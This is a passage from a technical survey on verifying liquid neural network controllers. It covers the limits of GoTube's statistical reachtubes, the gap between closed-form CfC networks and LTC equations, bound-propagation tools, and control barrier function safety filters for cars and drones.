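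The resulting error in the tube's size is much smaller than the error in the confidence. With 1,100 samples, the ball in this example is typically about 10 percent too small. With 20,000, the actual chance that it is large enough is still only 28 percent, but the typical shortfall is under 2 percent. Increasing μ is the fix that takes the least computation. With μ = 1.5, which the repository uses in its cart-pole example, about 230 samples would give an actual 95 percent chance that the ball is large enough in this system. The ten-second LTC result used μ = 1.1.

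SLR's formula has the same flaw, but its gradient ascent would make up for it in this example, because ascent from almost any starting point reaches the worst one.

GoTube's convergence theorem still holds, because its proof uses a lower limit on the size of every cap. The theorem establishes that some number of samples is enough, and a formula in the SLR paper shows how large that number can be. With 95 percent confidence, μ = 1.1 and the most favourable first sample, the number guaranteed to be enough is about 14,000 per stamp for a system with four variables and about 2.6 trillion for one with twelve. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of variables affects GoTube's performance exponentially.

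### What random pairs can miss

The estimate of Δλ is a second weak point. The proof needs a bound on the stretching factor along the whole line between a sample and the worst point, but GoTube measures how the factor varies between random pairs of points. If the factor rises steeply only in a small part of the ball, random pairs will rarely include points from that part.

A network with a threshold, such as the self-exciting neuron described earlier, could behave like this. Suppose a twelve-variable loop has such a threshold, and runs cross it only if one particular neuron starts above the centre by more than 90 percent of the ball's radius. These starting points make up about 14 millionths of the ball's surface, so 20,000 random samples would miss all of them about three times out of four. GoTube would then estimate a small Δλ, draw large caps and report high confidence, unless samples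 just below the threshold already showed unusual stretching.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the underlying difficulty is general. They consider methods that reconstruct a reachable set from the end states of random runs, and ask how many runs are needed for every part of the true set to lie within a distance r of the reconstruction, and vice versa. In the worst case, the number grows like

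(e^(L·T)/r)^n

where n is the number of variables, T is the horizon and L limits how fast the system's rate of change can vary between states. With twelve variables, halving r multiplies the number by 4,096, and if L is 1 per second, each additional second multiplies it by about 160,000. The lower bound does not apply directly to GoTube, which uses stretching factors as well as end states and has to find only one radius instead of a whole shape. But Liu and colleagues' warning about small regions does apply. A set that contains 95 or 99 percent of the probability can still leave out a thin region that reaches far from the rest.

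The published theorem is also weaker than the one in the preprint. The preprint defines the worst distance as the maximum over the whole starting ball, while the AAAI paper takes the maximum over a set of m points in the ball. The proof estimates Δλ from random draws, so the published theorem covers only m random runs. The two versions would be equivalent if the points could be chosen freely, because one of them could then be the worst point.

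Plain simulation can provide a guarantee of that kind without caps or stretching factors. Suppose N runs are simulated from random points on the surface, and m more are simulated later. At a given time, each of the N + m runs is equally likely to be the farthest from the centre run, so the chance that the farthest is a new one is m/(N + m). With 20,000 initial runs, the next 1,000 all stay within the largest distance seen so far at that time with a probability of just over 95 percent, even with μ = 1.

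GoTube was supposed to improve on plain simulation by covering the states between the samples. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a survey of methods for certifying learned controllers, draws the same distinction. Probabilistic checks that use simulated runs bound how often violations occur across a distribution of runs and need not account for the worst case.

### Between the stamps and inside the solver

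GoTube encloses the states at each time stamp but not those in between. For the cart-pole, a safety check could easily cover this gap by adding a small margin. The controller's force is limited to 10 newtons, so near upright the pole's angular acceleration is at most about 18 radians per second squared. Between stamps 0.02 seconds apart, the tilt can therefore stray from a straight line between its values at the stamps by at most about 0.05 degrees. Each plant would need its own calculation of the margin.

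The solver's error is harder to deal with. LRT-NG bounds the error in its centre run and adds that bound to the radius. GoTube's theorem treats the simulated runs as exact solutions, but the program computes them with ordinary numerical solvers. An error that affects all runs in the same way shifts the centre run, and the ball with it, but barely changes the distances between runs. The fast variables in the LTC loop also make accurate solutions harder to compute. Comparing solutions at two step sizes would give strong evidence about whether the error is small next to the ball's radius, but it would not bound the error.

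### No unsafe set

Gruenbacher and colleagues state that GoTube provides safety guarantees "if a set of states to be avoided is given", but none of their experiments includes such a set. The SLR paper describes how the check would work. The program starts with a large μ, which needs few samples, and tests whether the ball overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, the program lowers μ and adds samples until the ball either clears the unsafe set or is as tight as the available computation allows.

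The missing check for the LTC cart-pole would have been worthwhile and needed only one simulation. If the tube's 2-degree limit is right, every run from the starting ball stays within CartPole-v1's 12-degree limit as long as the centre run never tilts beyond 10 degrees. This property is trivial over 0.35 seconds, but maintaining it for ten seconds takes a working controller, because with no force on the cart, a pole that starts at the centre of the ball would pass 12 degrees after about 1.5 seconds. The result would still cover only a tiny fraction of CartPole-v1's starting states.

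### Confidence as a substitute for proof

The group argues for statistical bounds on practical grounds. Sound tools guarantee their enclosures but are less accurate and slower, and on neural controllers the enclosures blew up within about a second. GoTube's enclosures stay tight over long horizons, and users can tighten them further by accepting a longer runtime. Neubauer presents LRT-NG and GoTube as complementary ways to make such controllers feasible for safety-critical applications.

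Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), whose *TNODEV* presents a sound verifier for the same class of networks, reject that use. They consider SLR and GoTube appropriate for runtime monitoring and statistical assurance, but argue that a method with any chance of missing a dangerous run is not good enough when lives depend on the system. *TubeDAgger* is an example of the use they accept. It builds a GoTube tube around the states that a learned expert controller visits, as part of a method for reducing how often the expert has to step in while another controller is training.

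Taken literally, their standard is too strict, because a real car or drone also has sensors and motors that fail with some probability, and a sound proof about a model doesn't remove those risks. If GoTube could show that its tube had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, that chance would matter much less than errors in the model of the plant.

GoTube cannot show that with any realistic amount of computation. By the formula for the margin, an error probability of one in a billion at a single time stamp would require about 4 × 10^19 batches of pairs. Even the 95 percent confidence for the LTC tube is not established, because of how GoTube combines the caps. The ten-second tube is good evidence that this controller keeps the pole up from a very small set of starting states, and it is probably close to the true reachable set in size, but its confidence level should not be used as a probability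 in a safety argument.

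## Closed-form networks and the gap between the equation and the deployed program

LRT-NG and GoTube produce reachtubes that enclose the solutions of the LTC's differential equation, but no car or drone computes those solutions exactly. A CfC controller, like the one that did best in the red-chair flights, evaluates a formula once per camera frame. An LTC controller takes a few solver steps per frame. A reachtube for the equation applies to the car or drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the equation's solutions and the program's output.

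### From the equation to a formula

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, started from the simplest possible LTC, a single neuron with one input and no connection to itself. Here f depends only on the input, so the equation is linear in x. With w = 1/τ, it reads

dx/dt = −[w + f(I)]·x + f(I)·A

They then add a second constant, w·A, which makes the equation symmetrical:

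dx/dt = −[w + f(I)]·(x − A)

The gap between x and A now shrinks at the rate w + f, so the solution is

x(t) = A + (x(0) − A) · e^(−w·t) · e^(−S)

where S is the integral of f from time 0 to t, in other words the total effect of the input so far. This is exact for the modified equation. If the input stays constant between frames, S is a sum with one term per frame. To avoid keeping track of that history, Hasani and colleagues replace the last factor with an expression that uses only the current input:

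x(t) ≈ A + (x(0) − A) · e^(−w·t) · e^(−f(I)·t) · f(−I)

The factor f(−I) is the same S-shaped curve evaluated at the negated input, so it is small when f(I) is large.

The added constant makes the LTC neuron in the opening example (τ = 10 seconds, A = 1) settle at 1 for every input, whereas in the original equation the level at which it settles depends on the input. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the change may look profound, but report that it had a marginal effect in their numerical experiments.

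### A loose error bound

Hasani and colleagues prove that the formula differs from the exact solution of the modified equation by at most

|x(0) − A| · e^(−w·t)

The proof uses the fact that both solutions equal A plus (x(0) − A)·e^(−w·t) multiplied by some number between 0 and 1, and two such numbers differ by at most 1. The same argument works for any number in that range, including 0, so the constant approximation x = A satisfies the same bound even though it ignores the input and the starting state.

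A small example shows how much room that leaves. Let f be the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−I)), hold the input at 0 so that f is 0.5, and start a neuron with τ = 10 and A = 1 at x = 0:

| Time | LTC equation | Modified equation | Closed-form formula | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 10 s | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

At time zero, the formula does not return the neuron's initial state, because the factor f(−I) is already 0.5. The bound covers the gap between the third and fourth columns but not the gap between the second and third. The bound becomes tight only after several time constants, and a controller that restarted the formula at each of 30 frames a second would never run it that long. After one frame, the bound is still 99.7 percent of the neuron's initial distance from A.

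Hasani and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Their worst case is an input that stays very low and then jumps just before time t. The exact neuron has hardly moved towards A by then, but the formula uses only the new input and puts the neuron almost at A. A camera exposed to sudden glare could produce such an input.

The practical evidence for the formula is better than the theorem. Hasani and colleagues put the trained parameters of the 19-neuron driving network into the formula and compared its output neuron with that of the differential equation on recorded test drives. The mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08 in the neuron's state. This average over recorded drives does not bound the error on other inputs. The formula's steering also had no effect on the recorded images, and an error in one neuron probably could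 not spread to the others, because the published translation algorithm takes the LTC neurons' own activity as an input.

That algorithm also goes beyond the theorem, which covers one neuron with one synapse. For a neuron with several synapses, it computes the formula for each synapse and adds the results. If two synapses both have A = 1, the total approaches 2 over time. The LTC's state bound keeps the same neuron below 1, so the translated network can exceed a bound that provably holds for the original.

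According to MIT EECS's news item on the work, *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, replacing the driving network's equations with the closed form "would give you the exact behavior". The paper does not support "exact", and its own wording became more careful between versions. The preprint, *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), offers an algorithm to translate "a trained LTC network", while the journal version translates only "the architecture of an LTC network".

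### The trained CfC is a new network

The formula was hard to train, so the CfC that people use differs from it in several ways. The exponential drives the state towards A so quickly that the training signal fades, and Hasani and colleagues therefore replaced it with a sigmoid, which changes more gently. They replaced the constants x(0) − A and A with small networks g and h, and multiplied h by a second gate so that the two gates add up to 1. The three networks f, g and h share their first layers. The result is

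x(t) = s(−f·t)·g + [1 − s(−f·t)]·h

where s is the sigmoid, t is the time since the last input, and f, g and h are functions of the previous state and the current input. Each new state is a weighted average of g and h, and f determines how the weights change with elapsed time.

This formula no longer solves the LTC equation, even approximately. The solution of a differential equation does not change if no time passes, but in the CfC, t = 0 makes both gates 0.5 and the state jumps to the midpoint of g and h. (Hasani and colleagues describe the sigmoid as close to 1 at t = 0, which is not true of the formula as printed.) With a constant input, a differential equation reaches the same state in one step of a second as in two steps of half a second, but a CfC generally does not. The paper's comparison of solvers lists the CfC's approximation error as "not relevant", which is fair because a trained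 CfC has no underlying equation to approximate.

The benchmarks also suggest that the CfC's strengths come from the network itself rather than from the formula behind it. In a task that involved predicting the movements of a simulated walking robot from irregularly timed data, the network closest to the untrained formula, which keeps the exponential, had a mean squared error of 0.948, against 0.662 for the LTC. The full CfC had an error of 0.643 and trained about ten times as fast as the LTC. The team also tested the new networks in a Lexus driving at 30 km/h along a private one-kilometre test road. The recurrent part of the CfC had around 4,000 parameters, compared with 1,065 in the earlier NCP. Every network completed the lane-keeping task, including the LSTM and the purely convolutional one, so the test did not show which was better.

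Some CfC controllers omit the time variable t. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained CfCs to play Atari games and to control a simulated running animal. Their gate is a sigmoid of a network's output, with no t in it, so the model is an ordinary gated recurrent network that updates once per step.

A certificate for an LTC therefore doesn't carry over to a CfC, even one that learned the same task from the same data. The two networks have different formulas and weights, and the error bound above doesn't relate one network's formula or weights to the other's. The theorem that connects LTCs to causal models doesn't carry over to CfCs either. Hasani and colleagues speculate that inferring causality may be more straightforward with the differential equation than with the closed form.

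The verification methods don't carry over unchanged either. GoTube samples only the surface of the starting ball because two runs of a differential equation never merge. Hasani and colleagues note that CfCs need not be invertible, so two different states can lead to the same next state. The farthest run could then start inside the ball, where GoTube doesn't sample.

### What an LTC controller runs

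Deployed LTC controllers also differ from their equations. In the LTC paper, Hasani and colleagues compute each new state with a fixed number of the weighted-average steps described earlier. They designed this solver because the equations are stiff and standard Runge–Kutta solvers would need too many steps. The software of Lechner and Hasani (2022) takes six steps per input by default.

For a neuron with constant f, six solver steps per frame approximate the equation closely. Let k = w + f be the neuron's rate and T the length of a frame. Over one frame, the equation multiplies the neuron's distance from its resting point by e^(−kT), and the program multiplies it by 1/(1 + kT/6)^6. With kT = 1, these factors are 0.368 and 0.397. The difference never exceeds about 4 percent of the starting distance, although with a single step per frame it can reach 20 percent. Under a constant input, the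 program and the equation also have the same resting states, because a solver step leaves a state unchanged only where dx/dt is zero.

The network can settle at an equilibrium under the equation but not in the program. The solver uses the new state wherever x appears outside f, which keeps it stable, but it computes f from the old states. If f changes quickly with x, the program can overshoot. Take a neuron with τ = 1 second. One synapse pulls it towards 1 with a constant strength of 5, and through a second synapse the neuron pulls itself towards 0 with strength 20/(1 + e^(−20·(x − 0.4))). The equation settles at about 0.37. With one frame per second and six steps per frame, the program ends up alternating between 0.27 and 0.49 at successive steps. Because six is an even number, a program that starts at 0 finishes every frame at about 0.27.

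The program and the equation both stay within the state bound here, but a sound tube of radius 0.05 around the equation's run would not contain the program's state at the end of any frame. The oscillation disappears when the steps are shorter than about 0.09 seconds. A controller that runs at 30 frames a second takes steps of about 0.006 seconds, so this neuron would not oscillate in it, but a neuron 20 times as fast would. The tiny steps that LRT-NG needed suggest that trained LTCs can contain fast neurons.

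The program also differs from the analysed loop in when it reads the sensors. In the equations that LRT-NG and GoTube enclosed, the force on the cart changes continuously with the neurons. A deployed controller usually reads its sensors once per frame and holds its command until the next frame, which is called sample-and-hold. The processor also rounds every number it computes, and this difference remains even after the solver and the timing are accounted for.

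### Bounding the difference

One remedy is to keep the reachtube for the equation and enlarge it by a bound on the program's error. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) do this in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* for a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Its discrete counterpart is a residual network, which adds a layer's output to its input. For dx/dt = F(x) starting at u, the residual network computes u + F(u), which is a single Euler step of one time unit.

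A standard result about Taylor series, the Lagrange remainder, gives the difference between the two outputs as

½ · F′(x) · F(x)

where F′ is the matrix of slopes and x is the state at some unknown moment during the run. Since the moment is unknown, Sayed and colleagues compute a reachtube for the whole interval and bound this expression over every state in the tube. The result is a set that contains all possible errors. Adding it to an enclosure of one model's outputs gives an enclosure of the other's.

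Sayed and colleagues used a test case with five variables and a tanh network, starting from a box with sides of roughly 0.05 to 0.16. The largest error was 0.064, compared with 0.64 under an earlier bound that used a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The earlier bound's error set had about 16 million times the volume and was too large to prove the safety property. With the tighter set, they proved that the first two variables ended in a given safe region, first for the differential equation using the residual network, then for the residual network using the differential equation.

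In the first direction, the method saves less work than it seems to, because it needs a reachtube of the differential equation before it can bound the error. The second direction, from equation to program, would be the useful one for an LTC that already has a reachtube, but the result doesn't apply directly. The tested system has no input or plant and takes one Euler step, whereas a liquid controller takes six steps of a different solver, receives a new input every frame, and acts on a plant that determines its next input.

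The last difference matters most, because errors feed back in a closed loop. A solver error in the first frame acts like a shifted starting state, and in GoTube's ten-second cart-pole tube at least one such shift grew about 190-fold. Each later frame adds its own error, which has less time to grow. A sound method would have to add the error set at every frame inside the loop, since adding it once at the end would miss this growth.

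Another option is to change the program so that it matches the equation. Razzaq and colleagues report that Cantini and colleagues have since found an exact closed form for LTC networks, which a recursive algorithm computes to any desired precision. Designers could use this algorithm in an LTC controller to make the solver's part of the gap as small as they wanted, but the controller would still sample its sensors once per frame.

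### Verifying the update itself

The remaining option is to analyse the program instead of the network's differential equation. One frame of a CfC is a map from the old state, the sensor reading and the elapsed time to a new state and a command. An LTC frame is also a map, but six times as long. The loop then alternates between running the map once and letting the plant follow its own differential equation for one frame with the command held fixed.

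Bound-propagation tools are built for maps of this kind. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool works. The tool represents a function as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and sigmoids. For each operation, it finds one linear function that lies below the true output and one that lies above it over the current range of inputs. Combining these gives linear lower and upper bounds on the final output in terms of the original inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the input region and bounds the pieces separately, processing tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues suggest enclosing one step of a system this way and repeating the process for reachability analysis.

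*Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* applies the same idea to neural differential equations with a method called GAINS. Solvers with adaptive step lengths are harder to analyse because different inputs lead to different sequences of operations. GAINS restricts the solver to a discrete set of step lengths, stores the possible solver runs efficiently as a graph, and propagates bounds through it. It was tested on computer vision and time-series forecasting, without a plant. The LTC's solver is simpler in this respect because it takes the same number of steps every time.

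A CfC needs one network evaluation per frame instead of the LTC program's six, so ten seconds at 30 frames a second take 300 evaluations instead of 1,800. Its state bound is also simpler. Each new state is a weighted average of g and h, so if both networks end in a tanh, every state lies between −1 and 1 after the first update, whatever the input, the elapsed time and the sign of f. The LTC's bound requires positive weights and a starting state inside the limits. Hasani and colleagues allow any choice of networks, however, and a CfC whose g and h have unbounded outputs has no such guarantee.

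### The gate that appears twice

The CfC formula uses the gate once as s and once as 1 − s, and a tool that treats the two as unrelated loses precision, just as it does with the repeated f in the LTC equation. Suppose that over some set of states s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, g between 0 and 0.2, and h between 0.4 and 0.6. For a fixed s, the output is lowest when g = 0 and h = 0.4, which gives 0.4·(1 − s). This reaches its minimum of 0.12 at s = 0.7. The output is highest when g = 0.2 and h = 0.6, which gives 0.2·s + 0.6·(1 − s). This reaches its maximum of 0.48 at s = 0.3, so the range is [0.12, 0.48].

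If the gate can vary independently in each product, s·g lies between 0 and 0.14 and the other product lies between 0.3·0.4 = 0.12 and 0.7·0.6 = 0.42, so their sum lies in [0.12, 0.56]. The upper limit requires the gate to be 0.7 in one product and 0.3 in the other, which makes the weights add up to 1.4.

Rewriting the formula helped with the LTC but doesn't help much here, because h + s·(g − h) contains s only once but h twice, and interval arithmetic gives [−0.02, 0.54]. A better method uses the fact that the output is linear in s when g and h are fixed, so its extremes occur at the ends of the range of s. A tool can compute the output's lower and upper limits at s = 0.3 and at s = 0.7 and keep the outermost values, which gives the exact range with very little computation.

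A loose bound has little effect in one step, but the looseness compounds when a recurrent network repeats the update. If g and h both equal a neuron's old state, its true output never changes. Treating the gates as independent nevertheless multiplies the upper limit by up to 1.4 per step, or up to 29 after ten steps, which take a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The tanh would cap the limit at 1, but by then the enclosure would contain almost every state the neuron can have.

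Because s, g and h come from the same shared layers, not every combination of their values can occur. Even the exact gate calculation ignores this. Linear bounds capture part of the dependence, since they express all three in terms of the same inputs. However, the product of s and g is not linear, so the tool has to bound it again and loses some precision each time.

### Uncertain timing and errors that build up

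Elapsed time enters a CfC only through the gate, which makes it easy to verify the network for a range of frame intervals. If t = 1 is the usual interval and the camera may drop up to two frames in a row, t lies between 1 and 3. With f = 0.8, the gate falls from 0.31 to 0.08 as t increases over this range. If g is 0.2 and h is 0.6, the new state lies between 0.476 and 0.567, and this one calculation covers every delay in the range.

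The plant also moves during the delay. If a tool bounds the network's update and the plant's movement separately, the enclosure will include cases where the network updates as if one frame had passed while the car travelled for three. Keeping t as a shared variable, or splitting its range into pieces, avoids most of these cases. The effort seems worthwhile, given how much worse the drone controller of Huang and colleagues performed when its network used the usual interval.

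A formula without a solver still lets errors accumulate from frame to frame. For a single neuron, the effect of a small error in the old state on the new one is at most

max(|g′|, |h′|) + t·|f′|·|g − h|/4

times the error, where the primes are slopes with respect to the old state. If this factor is below 1 everywhere, errors in the network's state shrink. With slopes of at most 0.5 for g and h, a slope of at most 1 for f, t = 1 and tanh outputs as far apart as 2, the factor is exactly 1, so even modest slopes can leave no margin.

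Tumma and colleagues studied a related quantity, the largest factor by which the recurrent weight matrix can amplify a disturbance to the state. They proved that, for one common random initialization, removing more connections reduces this factor. CfCs with recurrent matrices of low rank, which have fewer independent directions, were the most robust to altered game images. They could also be easier to enclose, but the study measured game scores and did not test this. The factor also leaves out the gate, which contributes the second term in the formula above.

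### Existing tools and the missing analysis

Tools already exist to analyze the alternating loop of network and plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tackled 12 benchmarks. Three of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, combine a method for bounding the network with a method for enclosing the plant. CROWN-Reach, for example, takes linear bounds on the network's output and combines them symbolically with the polynomial sets that Flow\* uses for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and ignores the sample-and-hold, so it does not address the timing gap described above.

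The starting sets are much larger than the ball of starting states for the LTC cart-pole. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds while the car in front brakes. The lead car can start anywhere in a 20-metre stretch, and the tools must show that the distance between the cars stays safe for five seconds.

All these controllers are feedforward networks, which compute a command from the current plant state alone. Extending the tools to a CfC means adding every neuron's state to the set that passes from one frame to the next. For the drone controllers with 34 liquid neurons, this adds 34 variables to the drone's own. The relations between these variables matter too. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents another tool for such loops, states that a tight enclosure has to track how states depend on one another across the whole loop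 and over several time steps.

No reachability analysis of a trained CfC controller appears to have been published, with or without a plant. In 2022, Hasani and colleagues left open whether the differential equation or the closed form would be easier to verify. The closed form should help because it removes the solver and gives a simpler state bound. But the only closed-loop reachtubes for a liquid controller were computed for the LTC cart-pole controller's differential equation.

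## Safety enforced around the network

An unverified controller can still be part of a safe system if a component called a safety filter checks each command before it reaches the plant. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and alters the others, so the safety proof is about the filter instead of the network. Several developers of liquid networks have worked on safety filters since 2021, though mostly with other kinds of network.

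### Control barrier functions

A filter usually determines which commands are safe by using a control barrier function, a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. (It is unrelated to the network h in the CfC formula.) For a car approaching a line that it must not cross, h can be the remaining distance. The filter has to ensure that a run that starts in the set where h ≥ 0 never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. As with a Lyapunov function, the guarantee has no time limit.

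Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a smooth h, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary, where h = 0. The modern condition extends this to the whole set:

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

where a is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near the boundary it must fall slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

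Suppose that a car is 10 metres from its stopping limit, that the controller sets its speed v directly, and that a = 0.5 per second. Then h = 10 and dh/dt = −v, so the condition allows a speed of at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 metres per second. If the network outputs 3, the filter leaves it at 3, and if the network outputs 8, the filter reduces it to 5. If the network's output is always too high, the car always drives at the maximum allowed speed and the gap shrinks as 10·e^(−0.5t), to 3.7 metres after two seconds and 7 centimetres after ten, but never reaches 0.

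With several commands and several limits, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's that satisfies every condition. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared difference subject to linear inequalities, and a computer can solve a small one in milliseconds. The inequalities are linear in the command u because the method assumes that the plant's state x follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u.

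A real car takes acceleration commands, and acceleration does not appear in dh/dt. The remedy is to apply the rule twice. Define a second function ψ = dh/dt + a₁·h and require dψ/dt + a₂·ψ ≥ 0. For the car, this gives

acceleration ≤ a₁·a₂·h − (a₁ + a₂)·v

With both rates at 0.5, a car 10 metres away at 5 metres per second must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second it must still brake at 0.5, although that speed is well below the first rule's limit of 5. Raising a₂ to 2 would let it accelerate at up to 2.5 at the same speed. The rates therefore determine how cautious the car is, and badly chosen ones make it brake unnecessarily.

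### BarrierNet

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) lets a neural network choose the rates. The quadratic program is the network's last layer. The earlier layers output a proposed command and a positive value for each rate, and the program returns a command that satisfies the conditions. The program's solution is differentiable, so training can adjust the earlier layers through it. The safety theorem requires the rates to be Lipschitz continuous functions of the network's input but places no condition on the proposed command.

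The networks in that paper were fully connected, with no recurrent cells. In a simulated traffic merge, each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. Across ten trained models of each type, plain networks sometimes broke this limit. BarrierNet kept to it after learning from a cautious controller, but sometimes dipped slightly below it after learning from a controller that drove exactly at the limit.

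In a second task, a wheeled robot learned from 100 example runs to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. When the researchers enlarged the obstacle after training, the robot with the plain network took the same path and hit it, while the robot with BarrierNet steered around it. The results were similar in a third task, with an obstacle in three dimensions.

The better-known application is to a car that steers by camera. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a convolutional encoder followed by an LSTM rather than a liquid network, although Hasani and Rus co-wrote the paper. The network estimated the car's place in the lane, its heading and the position of any obstacle, and the barrier layer used these estimates to correct the acceleration and steering rate. The team trained the network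 on about 400,000 images from a simulator built on two hours of real driving.

These were the results for avoiding an obstacle in the simulator:

| Controller | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer and true positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, but the system still crashed in more than a quarter of its tests. It therefore does not meet the theorem's assumptions, although the paper's abstract calls the models "safety guaranteed".

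The team also drove a 2019 Lexus on a snowy rural test road, mostly around virtual obstacles and in a few cases around parked cars. The comparisons from these drives are qualitative. In one of the two obstacle cases shown, the car with the layer avoided a vehicle that the car without it did not.

Air-Guardian, a system that shares control of an aircraft with a human pilot, uses a liquid network. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) combines a continuous-depth network with a layer that compares the pilot's attention, measured by eye tracking, with the network's saliency map. MIT News identifies the network as a CfC and says that the system reduced the risk level of flights. However, the layer compares only attention, and the pilot and network can attend to the same things while the aircraft is heading somewhere unsafe.

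### Changing the network's weights or inputs

In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (2022), Xiao, Wang and colleagues from the same group also moved the barrier condition inside the network. The network's output x follows a learned differential equation. At each solver step, they change a chosen set of the network's weights by the smallest amount that satisfies dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0, where h is now a function of x.

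For example, let dx/dt = θ·z, where θ is a trained weight of 2 and z is the signal from the previous layer. Suppose x must stay below 1, so h = 1 − x, and let a = 5. At x = 0.9 and z = 0.5, the trained weight would increase x at a rate of 1. The condition allows a rate of at most 0.5, so the program lowers θ to 1 for this step. At the next step, it starts again from the trained value.

This works directly for weights in a linear output layer, where dh/dt is linear in the weights. For hidden layers, Xiao and colleagues let the weights change over time, choose their rates of change, and apply the condition twice. A third version adjusts the network's input instead of the weights.

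They tested the method on several tasks, always with fully connected networks inside the differential equation. None was an LTC or a CfC. A negative margin in the table means that the output broke a constraint, and the units differ between tasks:

| Task | Layer sizes | Margin without the method | Margin with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a spiral around two forbidden discs | 2, 50, 2 | −0.031 | 0.0002 to 0.003 |
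| Predict the motion of two simulated robots, with 34 limits each | 17, 64, 17 | −1.78 | 0.0 |
| Overtake a car using laser scans | 2, 64, 256, 512, 206 | −17.26 | 1.83 |

On the spiral, the mean squared error fell from 0.51 to between 0.39 and 0.44. Computation took roughly 2 to 19 times as long, depending on the layer and the number of weights. The robot task was a prediction task, and its 34 limits were the ranges seen in the recorded data. The guarantee therefore keeps the network's forecast within those ranges and does not control a robot.

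The overtaking task is closer to a safety property. The controlled car started at 18 metres per second behind one travelling at 13.5, and the researchers ran 100 simulated cases with noisy scans. The program slightly adjusted the 100 distance readings so that the network's command was safe. BarrierNet also kept a positive margin of 7.69. With a fixed-rate filter, the margin was 24.60, but the car drove much further from the ideal path.

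Xiao and colleagues' claim that the method extends barrier functions to unknown dynamics holds for the network's output, because the network's own equation is known. To keep a car from colliding, though, they first use the car's equations of motion to translate the collision constraint into a constraint on the command. They also assume that GPS or communication between the vehicles supplies both cars' positions and speeds.

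An LTC would fit this scheme in principle. Its equation is linear in the levels A towards which synapses pull each neuron, so a program could adjust those levels at each step. But when f is near zero, the adjustments would have to be very large, and the original state bound would not hold for levels outside the trained range. A CfC has no differential equation to constrain, so it would need a version of the condition for discrete steps, or an ordinary filter after its output.

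### What the guarantee assumes

The first premise is a correct model of the plant. If the car in the opening example slides forward at an extra 0.5 metres per second that the filter does not account for, the gap follows dh/dt = −0.5·h − 0.5, and the car comes to rest one metre past the line. Ames and colleagues note that the condition pushes a system back towards the safe set after noise or a model error has driven it out, but a persistent error can hold it outside. If the slide provably never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, stopping one metre earlier keeps the car from crossing the line.

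When no such bound is known in advance, the guarantee becomes statistical. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural differential equation during flight to predict the difference between a drone's nominal model and its actual motion. A statistical method called conformal prediction then estimates a bound on the prediction error, and the filter allows for the worst case within that bound. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, with the filter running 100 times a second. The neural network is used to model the drone, not to control it. The conformal bound holds for each new prediction with a chosen probability, so the chance that it holds throughout a flight may be lower, as with GoTube's time stamps.

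The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the plant's position. If a camera network always overestimates the gap by one metre, the filter allows a speed of 0.5·(h + 1), and the car again ends up one metre past the line. In the driving study, replacing the network's estimates with true positions cut crashes from 28 percent to 3 percent. Crashes were especially frequent when the estimate of the obstacle's sideways position was far off. If the estimate puts the obstacle on the wrong side of the lane, the filter can steer the car towards it. Adding a margin for estimation error would restore the guarantee only if the camera network's error has a proven bound.

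Even with perfect information, there may be no safe command. A car 10 metres from the line, travelling at 15 metres per second and able to brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop. The distance h is still positive, but the quadratic program has no solution within the braking limit. One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from h, which shrinks the safe set to states from which the car can stop in time. The stopping distance is easy to calculate for a car on a straight road, but finding an equivalent correction is hard for a plant with many variables.

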